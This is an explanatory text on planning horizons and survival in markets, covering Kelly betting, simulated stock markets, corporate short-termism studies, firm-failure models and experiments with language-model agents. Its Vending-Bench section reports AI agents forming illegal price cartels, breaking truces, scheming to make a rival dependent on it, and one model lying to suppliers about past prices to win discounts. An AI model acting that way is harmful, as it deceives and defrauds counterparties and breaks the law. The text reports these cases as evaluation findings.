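According to Coury and Sciubba, Blume and Easley found in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors with log utility and accurate beliefs accumulate wealth faster than anyone else. Other traders with equally accurate beliefs can vanish from the market because they take too much or too little risk, and mistaken traders can survive if their mistakes bring their bets closer to the Kelly rule. In Blume and Easley's later model, traders choose how much to save as well as how to invest, and their attitudes to risk no longer determine who survives.

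### Copying the richest trader

Imitation was hard to beat in many two-player games, but in a betting market it can lead to ruin. Massari (2017) studied a trader who always adopts the beliefs of whoever has been most successful so far, a strategy some online brokers offer customers. All the traders in this example have log utility and the same discount factor.

Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One always believes that heads has a probability of 0.6, and the other always believes 0.4. They are equally wrong, so neither is driven out of the market. The first leads whenever there have been more heads than tails, and the lead keeps changing. A trader who copies the leader switches beliefs only after the lead has changed, so they still bet like the old leader on the toss that puts the new leader in front.

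Each change of lead therefore cuts the ratio of the copier's wealth to the current leader's by a third. A fair coin produces about 12 changes of lead in 1,000 tosses on average. If all three traders start with equal wealth, 12 changes leave the copier with less than 1% of the leader's wealth, even without trading fees.

The imitators in the two-player games copied actions that stayed good in direct competition. In this market, the leader is ahead because of past tosses, which don't help predict the next one. Copying does much better if one trader really is the best, because the lead then stops changing hands and the copier loses wealth only a limited number of times.

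### Long and short memories in simulated stock markets

Most real investors have to estimate returns and risks from past prices. The economist Blake LeBaron built simulated stock markets to see whether traders who study long price histories would drive out those who study only recent prices.

The traders in LeBaron (1999), *Evolution and Time Horizons in an Agent-Based Stock Market*, all aim to maximise their utility over an infinite future, so they have the same planning horizon. They differ only in memory, which is how far back they look when they judge a trading rule. *Asset Pricing Model with Heterogeneous Investment*, which studies horizons that extend into the future, calls memory length and planning horizon "completely different and unrelated". Memory length is at best a rough proxy for planning horizon. Someone who will invest for 40 years has more reason to study old data than someone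 who will sell next month, but a patient investor could also decide that only recent data are relevant.

*Agent-based Financial Markets* (LeBaron, 2004) describes a market with cash that earns no interest and one stock, whose dividends grow and vary like those of American shares. The traders have log utility and can't borrow or bet on falling prices. They choose among trading rules that a computer keeps modifying and selecting. Some traders judge a rule by its results over the last six months, and others by up to 30 years of results. If longer records led to better choices, wealth should have moved to the traders with long memories until they owned the market.

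LeBaron (2002) simulated a financial market in *Calibrating an Agent-Based Financial Market to Macroeconomic Time Series*. When he allowed only traders with memories of 28 to 30 years, the price converged to the level that theory predicts for identical, well-informed investors. When he mixed traders with all memory lengths, the price swung far above and below that level and sometimes crashed, and traders with long memories had difficulty taking over.

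A later version makes it easier to see who survives and why. LeBaron (2010), in *Heterogeneous Gain Learning and the Dynamics of Asset Prices*, simulated 16,000 traders and 4,000 forecasting rules over 200,000 weeks, or almost 4,000 years. The rules belong to four families:

- Trend followers expect recent returns to continue.
- Fundamental traders expect the price to return to its usual level relative to dividends.
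- Short-term forecasters look for patterns in the last three weekly returns.
- Buy-and-hold investors rely on long-run averages.

A rule's memory is its half-life, the age at which an observation counts half as much as a new one. The half-lives are 1, 2.5, 7, 18 and 50 years, and a rule can use one to estimate returns and another to estimate risk. Traders whose rules do well grow wealthier. Traders also occasionally compare their rule with a randomly chosen alternative and switch if the alternative seems better.

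Buy-and-hold investors ended up with almost half of the wealth, followed by trend followers and then fundamental traders. Among trend followers and fundamental traders, wealth was spread over all five memory lengths for estimating returns and did not tend to move towards the longest. Only the short-term forecasters, who held very little wealth, relied mostly on long memories to estimate returns. To estimate risk, both they and the fundamental traders tended to use short memories.

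Short memories survived partly because they helped traders forecast risk. In this market, as in real ones, volatile weeks tend to follow volatile weeks, so recent data are a good guide to the next week's risk. Risk forecasts with the shortest memory had errors about 15% smaller than forecasts that always used the long-run average. Traders' estimated utility was about the same for every memory length, though LeBaron warns that these estimates are very noisy.

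The volatility that made short memories useful came largely from the traders who had them. LeBaron also ran the market with only long or only short memories:

| Half-lives in the market | How prices behaved |
|---|---|
| At least 40 years | Stable returns, close to a bell curve, with no volatile periods |
| 1 to 50 years | Long swings, sudden crashes and long volatile periods |
| 1 to 5 years | Sudden bursts and crashes, with prices soon back to normal |

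In a mixed market, a long bubble misleads fundamental traders with short memories. Past cases of high prices followed by a fall gradually drop out of their data, so they lose confidence in their own rule and stop selling when the stock is expensive. Quiet years also lower their estimates of risk, which encourages them to hold more stock near the top. After a crash, those estimates jump, and some fundamental traders become too cautious to buy when the stock is cheap. Traders with long memories would benefit from ignoring recent volatility in a calm market, but the market never becomes calm while enough short-memory traders remain.

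The simulation's results are evidence that competition need not favour traders who learn from the longest record, even over thousands of years. The simulation does not test Ramsey's conjecture, because every trader spends the same fraction of its wealth, so none can get ahead by saving more. It also doesn't vary how far ahead traders look, since in the 2010 version they all consider only the next period when choosing investments.

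Traders with little wealth can also have a large influence on prices. When LeBaron removed the short-term forecasters, who owned almost nothing, returns became easy to predict from one week to the next. These forecasters had been trading on such patterns as soon as they appeared, which eliminated the patterns and most of the forecasters' own opportunities for profit.

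## Long-term and short-term firms

The traders in these markets managed their own money, but in a listed company executives make the plans and shareholders own the profits. Executives may be less patient than shareholders. In a survey published in 2005, many American executives said they would turn down a worthwhile project if taking it on meant missing analysts' profit forecasts. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) reports the share as 78%, while *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) reports it as almost half in the same survey. Either figure suggests that some companies could gain by lengthening their executives' planning horizons.

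### Why successful firms look patient

Harvard Business Review's *Finally, Evidence That Managing for the Long Term Pays Off* (2017) reports that companies managed for the long term do better "on almost every financial measure that matters", and names Unilever, AT&T and Amazon as examples. But such a comparison cannot show that patience caused the success. Flammer and Bansal use "deep pockets" for one alternative explanation, that companies that are doing well worry less about the next few months and so can think about later years.

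Financial success can make a firm look more far-sighted than an equally patient competitor. Suppose two equally patient retailers want to open research laboratories. One has just had a hit product and opens its laboratory, while the other is close to breaking the terms of a bank loan and cancels its plans. Five years later, the first retailer is ahead and looks more far-sighted, even if its laboratory has produced nothing useful. Better managers or a growing market could also make a company both more profitable and more willing to invest.

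Comparing private companies with listed ones has a similar problem. Private companies have no analysts' forecasts to meet, so if they invested more, short-term pressure on listed companies might be the reason. But owners choose whether and when to list a company. If they tend to list it after its fastest growth, it would have invested less from then on even if it had stayed private.

### Close votes on executive pay

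Flammer and Bansal looked for changes in executives' incentives that were unrelated to how well the company was doing. Shareholders of American companies sometimes propose that executives receive more of their pay in forms tied to later results, such as shares they cannot sell for several years. The researchers collected 808 of these proposals, voted on between 1997 and 2012. Most failed by a wide margin, but a few votes were very close. At Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, a proposal passed in 2005 with 50.1% of the vote.

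Companies where a proposal for a new pay policy wins 50.1% of the vote should, on average, be much like those where it wins 49.9%. If only the first group adopts the policy, later differences between the groups probably come from it. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

On the day of the vote, a narrow pass raised a company's share price by 1.14% compared with a narrow failure, after adjusting for market movements. This estimate uses curves fitted to all 808 votes. A simple comparison gives 1.42% for the 65 votes within five percentage points of the threshold and 0.68% for the 152 votes within ten points.

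Share prices reflect only what investors expect, but profits later rose too. In the second to fourth years after a proposal narrowly passed, operating profit was higher by 0.9% of assets and by 1.9% of sales, and annual sales growth was 3.9 percentage points higher. In the year of the vote, all three measures were slightly lower, but chance could explain the differences. Companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents. A larger share of those patents was cited either very often or hardly at all, which suggests the companies took more risks.

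This is better evidence for longer horizons than a correlation would be, but it depends on a small number of close votes, and the increases in profit were only just statistically significant. The votes were not binding, so although long-term pay rose after proposals narrowly passed, some boards may have ignored the result. If so, the effect on companies that changed their policy would be larger than the estimates.

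Close votes may not be as random as the method requires. In *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), Bach and Metzger found that management wins far more than half of them and warned researchers against using the method routinely. In an earlier draft, *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (2016), they counted about 75% more proposals that failed by up to 1% of a company's shares than proposals that passed by the same margin. Management can often follow the count before the meeting and win over more voters. If executives who can block a proposal also run their companies differently, companies where proposals narrowly failed are not comparable to those where proposals narrowly passed.

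It is unclear how much this affects the votes on pay. In the draft, the imbalance appeared only on topics that professional voting advisers largely support and management typically opposes, such as removing defences against takeovers. Flammer and Bansal tested their own 808 votes and found no imbalance at the threshold.

The study also covers only companies with activist shareholders, which had on average more than seven times the assets of other listed companies. In the close votes, about half of the votes cast were for longer-term pay, so many shareholders presumably thought their executives were too short-sighted. Companies whose executives are already patient might gain nothing from longer-term pay. Flammer and Bansal write that some short-term pressure, such as the threat of a takeover, also raises a company's value.

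### What earnings targets cost

Terry studied the pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Unusually many American companies report profits just above the forecast, and relatively few report profits just below it. Companies can reach the forecast by cutting research, because under accounting rules they deduct research spending from profit immediately but spread the cost of a new machine over several years.

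At companies that just met their forecast, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less than at companies that just missed it. Growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 points lower. Top executives at companies that just met their forecast earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave in the following year. Terry does not treat these differences as effects of meeting the forecast, since healthier companies can more easily make the cuts needed to meet it.

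Terry argues that boards tolerate the targets, even if they discourage research, because some executives would otherwise spend too much on research to gain prestige or a larger company to run. If an executive values the prestige from each dollar of research as much as 9 cents of profit, they will keep spending until the last dollar brings in only 91 cents. If the board cuts their pay whenever profit misses the forecast, each extra dollar of research also raises their risk of a pay cut. A penalty of the right size offsets the 9 cents, so the executive stops where the last dollar brings in a dollar.

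Terry built this conflict into a model of the whole economy and fitted the model to company data. In the model, removing short-term pressure lowers the average company's value by about 1.25% but raises economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Growth rises because a company's research also helps other companies, a benefit its own shareholders do not take into account. In an earlier draft of the paper, Terry (2017) estimated that short-term pressure reduces growth by 0.1% a year, so the figure depends on how the model is built.

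Flammer and Bansal found that longer-term incentives raise a company's value, whereas in Terry's model short-term pressure raises it. Both could be right, because executives can care too little about later profits and too much about prestige. But the gain in Terry's model follows from assuming that executives want to overspend on research, while Flammer and Bansal measured what happened after real shareholder votes. Their result is therefore the stronger evidence, at least for large companies with dissatisfied shareholders. If Terry is right, competition for investors' money favours companies that put short-term pressure on their executives, although the economy would grow faster if none did.

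### Does competition leave only profit maximisers?

Competition might remove badly run companies even if few executives plan well. In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a firm will prosper and gain resources if its decisions match those of a well-informed profit maximiser, however it reaches them, and will tend to lose resources if they do not. He concluded that economists could treat the surviving firms as if they maximised expected profit. Alchian was more cautious, noting that a firm needs only to do better than its rivals to survive.

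Schaffer's spiteful firms are an exception to Friedman's argument only when they have enough market power to hurt their rivals. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that a firm is certain to fail eventually if it maximises profit, defined as the expected sum of all future dividends, discounted for delay. This problem does not depend on market power.

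In the simplest version of their model, a firm's earnings vary at random around a positive average. The firm adds them to a cash reserve, from which it pays dividends, and it fails if the reserve runs out. An extra dollar in the reserve makes failure less likely, but it adds less protection when the reserve is already large, and above some level the owners would rather have the dollar. The best policy is to pay nothing below this level and to pay out everything above it. The reserve therefore never grows past this level, and a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up.

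Suppose a firm earns 1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, and its reserve earns no interest. The table shows the best limit on the reserve for owners with different effective horizons, and how long the firm lasts on average if it starts with a full reserve.

| Owners' effective horizon | Largest reserve | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.6 million | 6.5 years |
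| 20 years | 8.4 million | about 120 years |
| 100 years | 15.2 million | about 4,000 years |

In this model, more patient owners keep a larger reserve, and their firms last much longer. But no firm can survive forever if its owners' planning horizon is finite.

Firms that hold back more cash can survive forever. If a firm pays a fixed dividend that is smaller than its average earnings, its reserve tends to grow without limit. The chance that it never fails is

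1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly dividend, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings. Let the firm in the example start with 8.4 million. If it pays 0.5 million a year, it has an 88% chance of never failing. But for owners with a 20-year horizon, those dividends are worth only 9.4 million, compared with 20 million under the best policy. If it pays 0.9 million a year, its chance of surviving forever falls to 34%, and its dividends are worth about 14 million.

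The profit-maximising firm fails because its owners prefer money now to a slightly lower risk of failure later. It is not short-sighted, since it takes every future dividend into account, and when its reserve is nearly empty, it even chooses its projects as if it cared only about survival. An agent that maximises the value of its future can therefore behave differently from one that tries to last as long as possible, however far ahead both look.

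Dutta and Radner point out that a firm with a better business than its rivals can pay investors the market rate of return and still have money left over for its reserve, so it can attract investment even though it pays out less than it could. If some firms in each new generation do this, firms that maximise profit eventually make up a negligible share of surviving firms.

Firms that never fail can take a very long time to outnumber profit maximisers. Suppose 100 firms start up every year, of which one never fails and the other 99 maximise profit and last 120 years on average. The number of profit maximisers levels off at about 12,000, so the permanent firms need about 12,000 years to catch up. Real industries change long before that, and Friedman's claim could describe a market fairly well for centuries.

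The result also fails if competitors can copy the most productive business instantly and without limit, because then only profit maximisers can attract investors. Takeovers, which Dutta and Radner did not model, could also weaken it, since a firm with a lot of cash is a tempting target.

### How the risk of failure shortens a horizon

An agent that might not survive to collect a reward has good reason to give it less weight. Suppose a firm has a yearly discount factor of 0.97 and a 10% chance of failing each year, whatever it does. It collects next year's profit only if it survives, so it should multiply that profit by 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87. It should multiply a profit t years away by both factors t times. The risk of failure cuts the firm's effective horizon from about 33 years to about 8, even though its owners are as patient as before.

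A risk of failure could reverse the decision of the patient battery maker described at the start. The new production line costs 5 million and saves 1 million a year from the third year on. If the line lasts until the end of year ten, a firm with a discount factor of 0.97 values those savings at 6.6 million and buys it. With a 10% yearly risk of failure, the same savings are worth 3.5 million, so the firm declines.

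Another reason to distrust correlations between patience and success is that the danger of failing may shorten a firm's planning horizon. If firms that plan only a short way ahead fail more often, their short horizons may be a result of that danger rather than the cause of the failures. Flammer and Bansal cite a 2010 study in which companies short of cash were less likely to make long-term investments. A weak company that copied a strong one's long-term projects might fail sooner.

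When a firm can reduce its own risk of failure, patience has the opposite effect. Suppose a firm earns 1 million a year, starting now, and can pay once to cut its yearly risk of failure from 10% to 5%. With a discount factor of 0.97, this raises the value of its profits from 7.9 million to 12.7 million, so it should be willing to pay up to 4.9 million. With a discount factor of 0.8, the gain is only 0.6 million. The patient firm therefore has much more reason to reduce its risk, and the lower risk then gives it reason to plan further ahead.

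### Simple rules against forecasting

Firms that plan ahead also need forecasts, and more sophisticated methods don't always produce better ones. *Rational Heuristics?* (Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy in which 50 firms make machines and 200 firms use them to produce consumer goods. Ten banks lend to the consumer-goods firms, and workers spend all their income. The machine makers keep inventing or copying better machines, so the economy keeps changing. Firms that run out of cash or customers go bankrupt, and new ones replace them.

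Each consumer-goods firm has to forecast its sales before it decides how much to produce and invest. Suppose it sold 80 units two periods ago and 100 in the last period. The simplest rule, naive expectations, predicts 100 again. A second rule moves the last forecast part of the way toward actual sales, so a firm that had forecast 90 now predicts 96.5. Two other rules extend the recent rise and predict 108 or 126. A fifth also uses the growth of the whole economy. In some runs, firms could switch between these rules according to how accurate each had been.

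Dosi and colleagues then let firms use recursive least squares, a statistical method, to estimate the best forecasting rule from past data. The firms did considerably worse in both the short and long run. The economy as a whole also did worse, with more unemployment, larger booms and slumps, and less innovation. The slightly more complex rules of thumb produced larger forecast errors than naive expectations and did not substantially improve the economy's performance.

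The main explanation is that one firm's forecast affects other firms' sales. If a firm wrongly expects sales to fall, it produces less and needs fewer workers. The workers it no longer needs have less to spend, so other firms sell less and may lower their own forecasts. The mistake spreads and makes the economy harder to predict. A method that fits past data closely can also overfit, as the courier did, and a new machine can make old data misleading.

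When firms could choose between least squares and the simple rules, they chose the simple ones, especially when abrupt changes in the economy were more frequent. This is the study's closest test of the two methods in competition, since its other results compare whole economies whose firms all forecast in similar ways. Those comparisons do not show how one sophisticated firm would do among simple ones. Dosi and colleagues accept that such a firm might gain, but expect others to copy it until the advantage disappears.

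The simulations vary how firms forecast, not how far ahead they plan, because every rule predicts only the next period's sales.

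## Language-model agents competing over long tasks

The firms in Dosi and colleagues' simulation followed forecasting rules written by researchers. Language models can now run a simulated firm, deciding what to buy, what to charge and which suppliers to trust. Contests between such models are the most direct evidence about current AI agents, but the competitors differ in many ways besides how far ahead they plan. Experiments that hold the model fixed avoid this problem, though their tasks are much simpler than running a business.

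### What METR's time horizon measures

To calculate a time horizon, METR has human experts do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. The earlier figure of 4 hours 49 minutes is for Claude Opus 4.5, and the AI company Anthropic has since released several newer versions.

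A time horizon can grow even if the agent looks no further ahead. Suppose an agent considers only the next step, and has a 1% chance of making a mistake it cannot recover from for every minute of human work in the task. Its time horizon is 69 minutes. If better training cuts that chance to 0.25%, its time horizon rises to 277 minutes. An agent that plans years ahead could also have a time horizon of a few minutes because it writes faulty code.

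### A year in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them manage businesses, uses much longer tasks. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a model ran a simulated vending machine. Each decision was simple, but a run took over 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages.

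The models mostly failed to carry out a routine consistently, which is a different weakness from not planning far enough ahead. A lack of memory probably did not cause these failures, because they did not tend to begin when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, became full.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It pays $2 a day for its location, and the run ends early if it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge, deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. A full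 run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut each other, trade or cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own bank balance at the end of the year. Every agent therefore has the same evaluation horizon. The benchmark does not set how far ahead an agent plans within that year, and the final balance does not show how far ahead it planned.

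Running a vending machine may not require much foresight. Suppose a crate of drinks costs $36, takes five days to arrive and then sells for $60 over ten days. Buying the crate makes sense on day 340 but not on day 360, because it would arrive on the last day and unsold stock has no value at the end. An agent that looks just over two weeks ahead gets both decisions right. As with the simulated batteries, a longer planning horizon may add little once it covers a full cycle of buying and selling.

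According to Andon Labs, the models that earn the most when playing alone tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining hard or changing suppliers. Persistence and bargaining skill could explain both habits.

### Price agreements in the Arena

Foresight should matter more when agents set prices against each other. Agents at the same location face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they all earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. They also know the date of the last round.

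In February 2026, according to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In a July contest, three agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to an account from the news site TechCrunch quoted in Reece (2026). One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

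Whether this was short-sighted depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day between them. At $2.15, each agent sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If the lower price attracts 180 of the 300 customers, Sol makes about $115. If the others notice the next day and a price war brings the price down to $1.60, each agent makes $10 a day. Sol gains about $50 once and loses $55 on each day of the war, so the betrayal loses money overall even if the war lasts only one day.

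If the rivals take a week to notice, Sol gains about $350, and the betrayal is profitable unless the price war lasts a week or more. An agent that ignores the future and an agent that correctly predicts that its rivals will react slowly would both cut the price to $2.14, so the price cut alone does not show which of them is planning ahead.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price agreements. In one run, it called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it. In another instance, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That takes more foresight than cutting a price by a cent, but Fable 5 still finished last.

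TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the standings for July. Each Arena agent knew that its rivals were AI models, but human names hid which model ran each machine, so the agents had to judge each other from their prices and emails. In Heller's version of the prisoner's dilemma, short-sighted players survived only if others could often recognise them.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no price agreements in the latest contest. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games.

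| Contest in 2026 | Games | Final standing | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both ahead of Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 took part in every game, and the three agents broke 14 truces |
| September | 4 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

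An agent that earns more when run alone does not always earn more in the Arena. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone, compared with $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but finished slightly behind it when they competed. In September, the three agents together earned 22% less in the Arena than they had alone. GPT-6 Sol's balance was 27% lower than in its solo runs and Opus 5.5's was only 12% lower, but GPT-6 Sol still finished well ahead.

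### Why the standings cannot isolate foresight

With so few games, luck could account for part of the standings. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games, but if the three agents were equally good, one of them would still win at least three out of four about a third of the time. Sol's large lead in money, and its similar lead when the models played alone, make it more likely that it was the best of the three, but they don't show what made it better.

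The models differ in their training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and earned less. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the benchmark, links the lower earnings to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of the model's training that had taught business skills, so they may not show that collusion had been profitable.

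The models also differ in how often they deal with rivals and how honest they are. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another, it asked for a discount, was refused, and then told a new supplier that the discounted price was what it currently paid. The new supplier matched it. Such a lie, when it succeeds, lowers costs within days, so it can raise an agent's balance without any long-range planning.

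In one comparison that held the model fixed, Andon Labs varied how much reasoning the model wrote before acting. Opus 4.8 earned much more at the "High" setting than at "Max", the setting with the most reasoning, while Fable 5 earned about the same at every setting. But the amount of reasoning is a poor measure of how far ahead a model looks, because a model can write a great deal about today's prices.

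Reasoning also costs money, which the contest does not deduct from earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515 alone and incurred $810 in model fees, while GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 and incurred $104. If Andon Labs deducted the fees, Astra's lead would shrink from $1,087 to $381. Claude models also managed a real shop in San Francisco for the company. From March to June 2026, the shop's revenue was $17,194 and the fees were $15,744. For a business with margins like these, planning in greater detail could easily add more in fees than it gained from better decisions.

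Andon Labs also has AI models running four radio stations. Petersson found that Claude spent its station's income almost as soon as it arrived, for instance on new songs, and showed little sign of investing for the long term. Its station still had about 60% of the four stations' listeners in late June. Petersson could not tell why listeners preferred it. The new songs may have attracted them, in which case the spending was a kind of investment.

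In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent their own businesses and compete to earn the most profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so losses of this size could result from either good or bad long-term plans.

### Greedy choice and lookahead in one model

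In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed only how it chose its next step. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things with links that show how they are related. Every question came with a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so the agent had an accurate map.

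Suppose a question asks for the official language of the country where a film's director was born. From the film, one link leads to the film's language and another to its director. The language link sounds closer to the question but gives the wrong answer. The correct path goes to the director, then the birthplace, the country and finally its language.

Wang and colleagues compared three methods. A greedy agent takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several promising paths open but still ranks them by the immediate scores of the links so far. A lookahead agent tries out possible continuations of each link and considers their results before it moves.

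The greedy agent's accuracy dropped sharply as the questions required longer paths. Beam search helped only a little, while the lookahead agent's accuracy declined more slowly. The test also included traps, which were links with a high immediate score that led away from the answer. The greedy agent and beam search often fell into these traps at the first step, the lookahead agent much less often.

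Wang and colleagues then tested how much the first step mattered by choosing it for the agents. All three methods performed equally well when every agent started on the correct link, and all of them failed when every agent started on a trap. Because the intervention changed only the first step, this is strong evidence that early short-sighted choices caused most of the difference between the methods.

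Wang and colleagues also proved that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. If it scores link A higher than link B, someone could build a graph in which A leads to a dead end and B leads to a prize, and the agent would miss the prize however large it was. Beam search that keeps five paths fails in the same way if five dead ends score higher than the correct link. An agent that looks one step further avoids the mistake if that step reveals the prize.

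The same construction works against a lookahead agent if the prize lies beyond its planning horizon. The proofs show that short-sighted choices can lead to much worse results, but not how often real tasks have this structure.

The researchers then built a planner called FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation). It uses Monte Carlo tree search, like Leela Chess Zero, to simulate sequences of actions and uses the results to evaluate the first step. It takes only that step, then plans again. FLARE with Llama 3.1 8B often outperformed step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model from 2024.

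These tests meet most of the conditions under which a longer planning horizon should help. The map is exact, the agent can score the results of its actions while it plans, and no rival reacts to it. Lookahead also uses more computation, since the agent evaluates many continuations for each move. An agent in the Arena would have to guess how suppliers, customers and competitors will respond, and errors in those guesses could build up as they did in the learned models of simulated robots.

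A model that does not search explicitly may still have learned some foresight in training. Wang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can build long-term planning into a model's parameters, as it did in OpenAI Five, but argue that such a model cannot revise its early commitments. The search-free chess networks played well despite this limitation, though adding search made Leela considerably stronger. Results from a small 2024 model therefore do not reliably show how greedy the newest models are.

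### Telling a model how far ahead to look

A researcher can also change an agent's horizon by changing its instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) did this with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, each agent chose how much to produce, as in the Cournot experiments described earlier. In another, the agents bid for shares of a limited resource.

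Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore later rounds chose the best reply to the others' last moves, and play settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over all rounds recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their actions very slowly and explored little. Their final outcome depended on their first moves, which were partly random. When the instructions did not mention a horizon, agents switched unpredictably between the two behaviours.

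The slow changes could easily cause the agents to miss out on profit. In the earlier market, where the price was 109 minus combined output and each unit cost 1, two firms that each produced 36 earned 1,296 a round, but each would earn 1,458 if both cut their output to 27. A firm that considered only the current round would then raise its output to about 40, so the firms need some concern for later rounds to stay at 27. Yet telling the agents to maximise the total did not reliably lead them to cooperate.

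The agents cooperated when Yao and colleagues also explained what they could gain by doing so. In the bidding game, two agents divide a resource worth 2 in proportion to their bids, and each pays what it bids. At the equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and receive half the resource, worth 1, so each gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still receive half each but gain 0.9. The researchers told the agents that everyone would benefit from lower bids, and suggested bidding low as a signal and punishing a rival that took advantage.

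In one game, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second bid 0.2. The first agent received a third of the resource and earned 0.57, while the second earned 1.13. If the second agent bid 0.2 again, the first could earn the most in the next round, 0.94, by bidding about 0.43. It stayed at 0.1 instead, accepting a lower payoff than its rival for now, because it reasoned that the rival would probably match the low bid and that both would then earn 0.90.

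Over repeated games, the bids came close to those that maximised the agents' combined payoff. However, the agents' instructions already included most of the strategy, including the signal and the punishment. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a far-sighted plan when someone describes it, but not that a long horizon leads a model to find one.

The agents also became less cooperative as the end approached. To describe this, Yao and colleagues fitted a formula for the weight that an agent puts on other agents' payoffs. If all moves are visible, the formula is

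weight = (rounds left / total rounds) × e^(−λE)

where E is how far the others' combined action exceeds the cooperative level and λ is a constant that sets how strongly the agent reacts. If nobody exceeds that level in a ten-round game, the weight is 0.6 with six rounds left, 0.1 with one round left and zero at the end. The agents' cooperation therefore weakened steadily, whereas most people in the prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperated until the last few rounds.

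The weight drops almost to zero as soon as a rival breaks the pattern. It also stays close to zero when agents see only the total of all bids or outputs, and in that case they did not reach the cooperative outcome. Yao and colleagues derived the formula from the models' written reasoning and fitted it to their moves, so it describes these games and may not apply to others.

In these games, every agent received the same kind of instruction, so the results show what happens when all players have a short horizon or all have a long one, but not which kind of player would win in a mixed contest. A far-sighted agent might do very well against one told to consider only the current round, as many people did against the best-response program. The opponent-shaping experiment with two copies of gemma-2-2b-it came closer to a mixed contest, and the copy trained over the longer horizon won.

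### Sharing a renewable resource

Agents that compete for a common resource may need each other to be patient. Suppose five boats share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If each boat takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the boats can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after a month.

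One far-sighted agent cannot save the fish stock by itself. If it takes 10 tonnes while the other four take 20 each, only 10 of the lake's 100 tonnes remain, which grow to 20. If it takes 2 tonnes in the second month and the others take 4 each, it has 12 tonnes after two months and each of the others has 24. The lake is nearly empty again, so the agent is unlikely to catch up. Fishing less helps it only if it persuades the others to do the same or can stop them from overfishing.

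In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on GovSim, a simulation of this kind of shared resource. In one group, each agent used theory of mind, predicting what the others would do and choosing its best response. In the other group, each agent looked at the shared situation and its assigned role, and worked out how the whole group should divide the task. Both groups had the same information, but the total gain was 207 with theory of mind and 400 with the other method.

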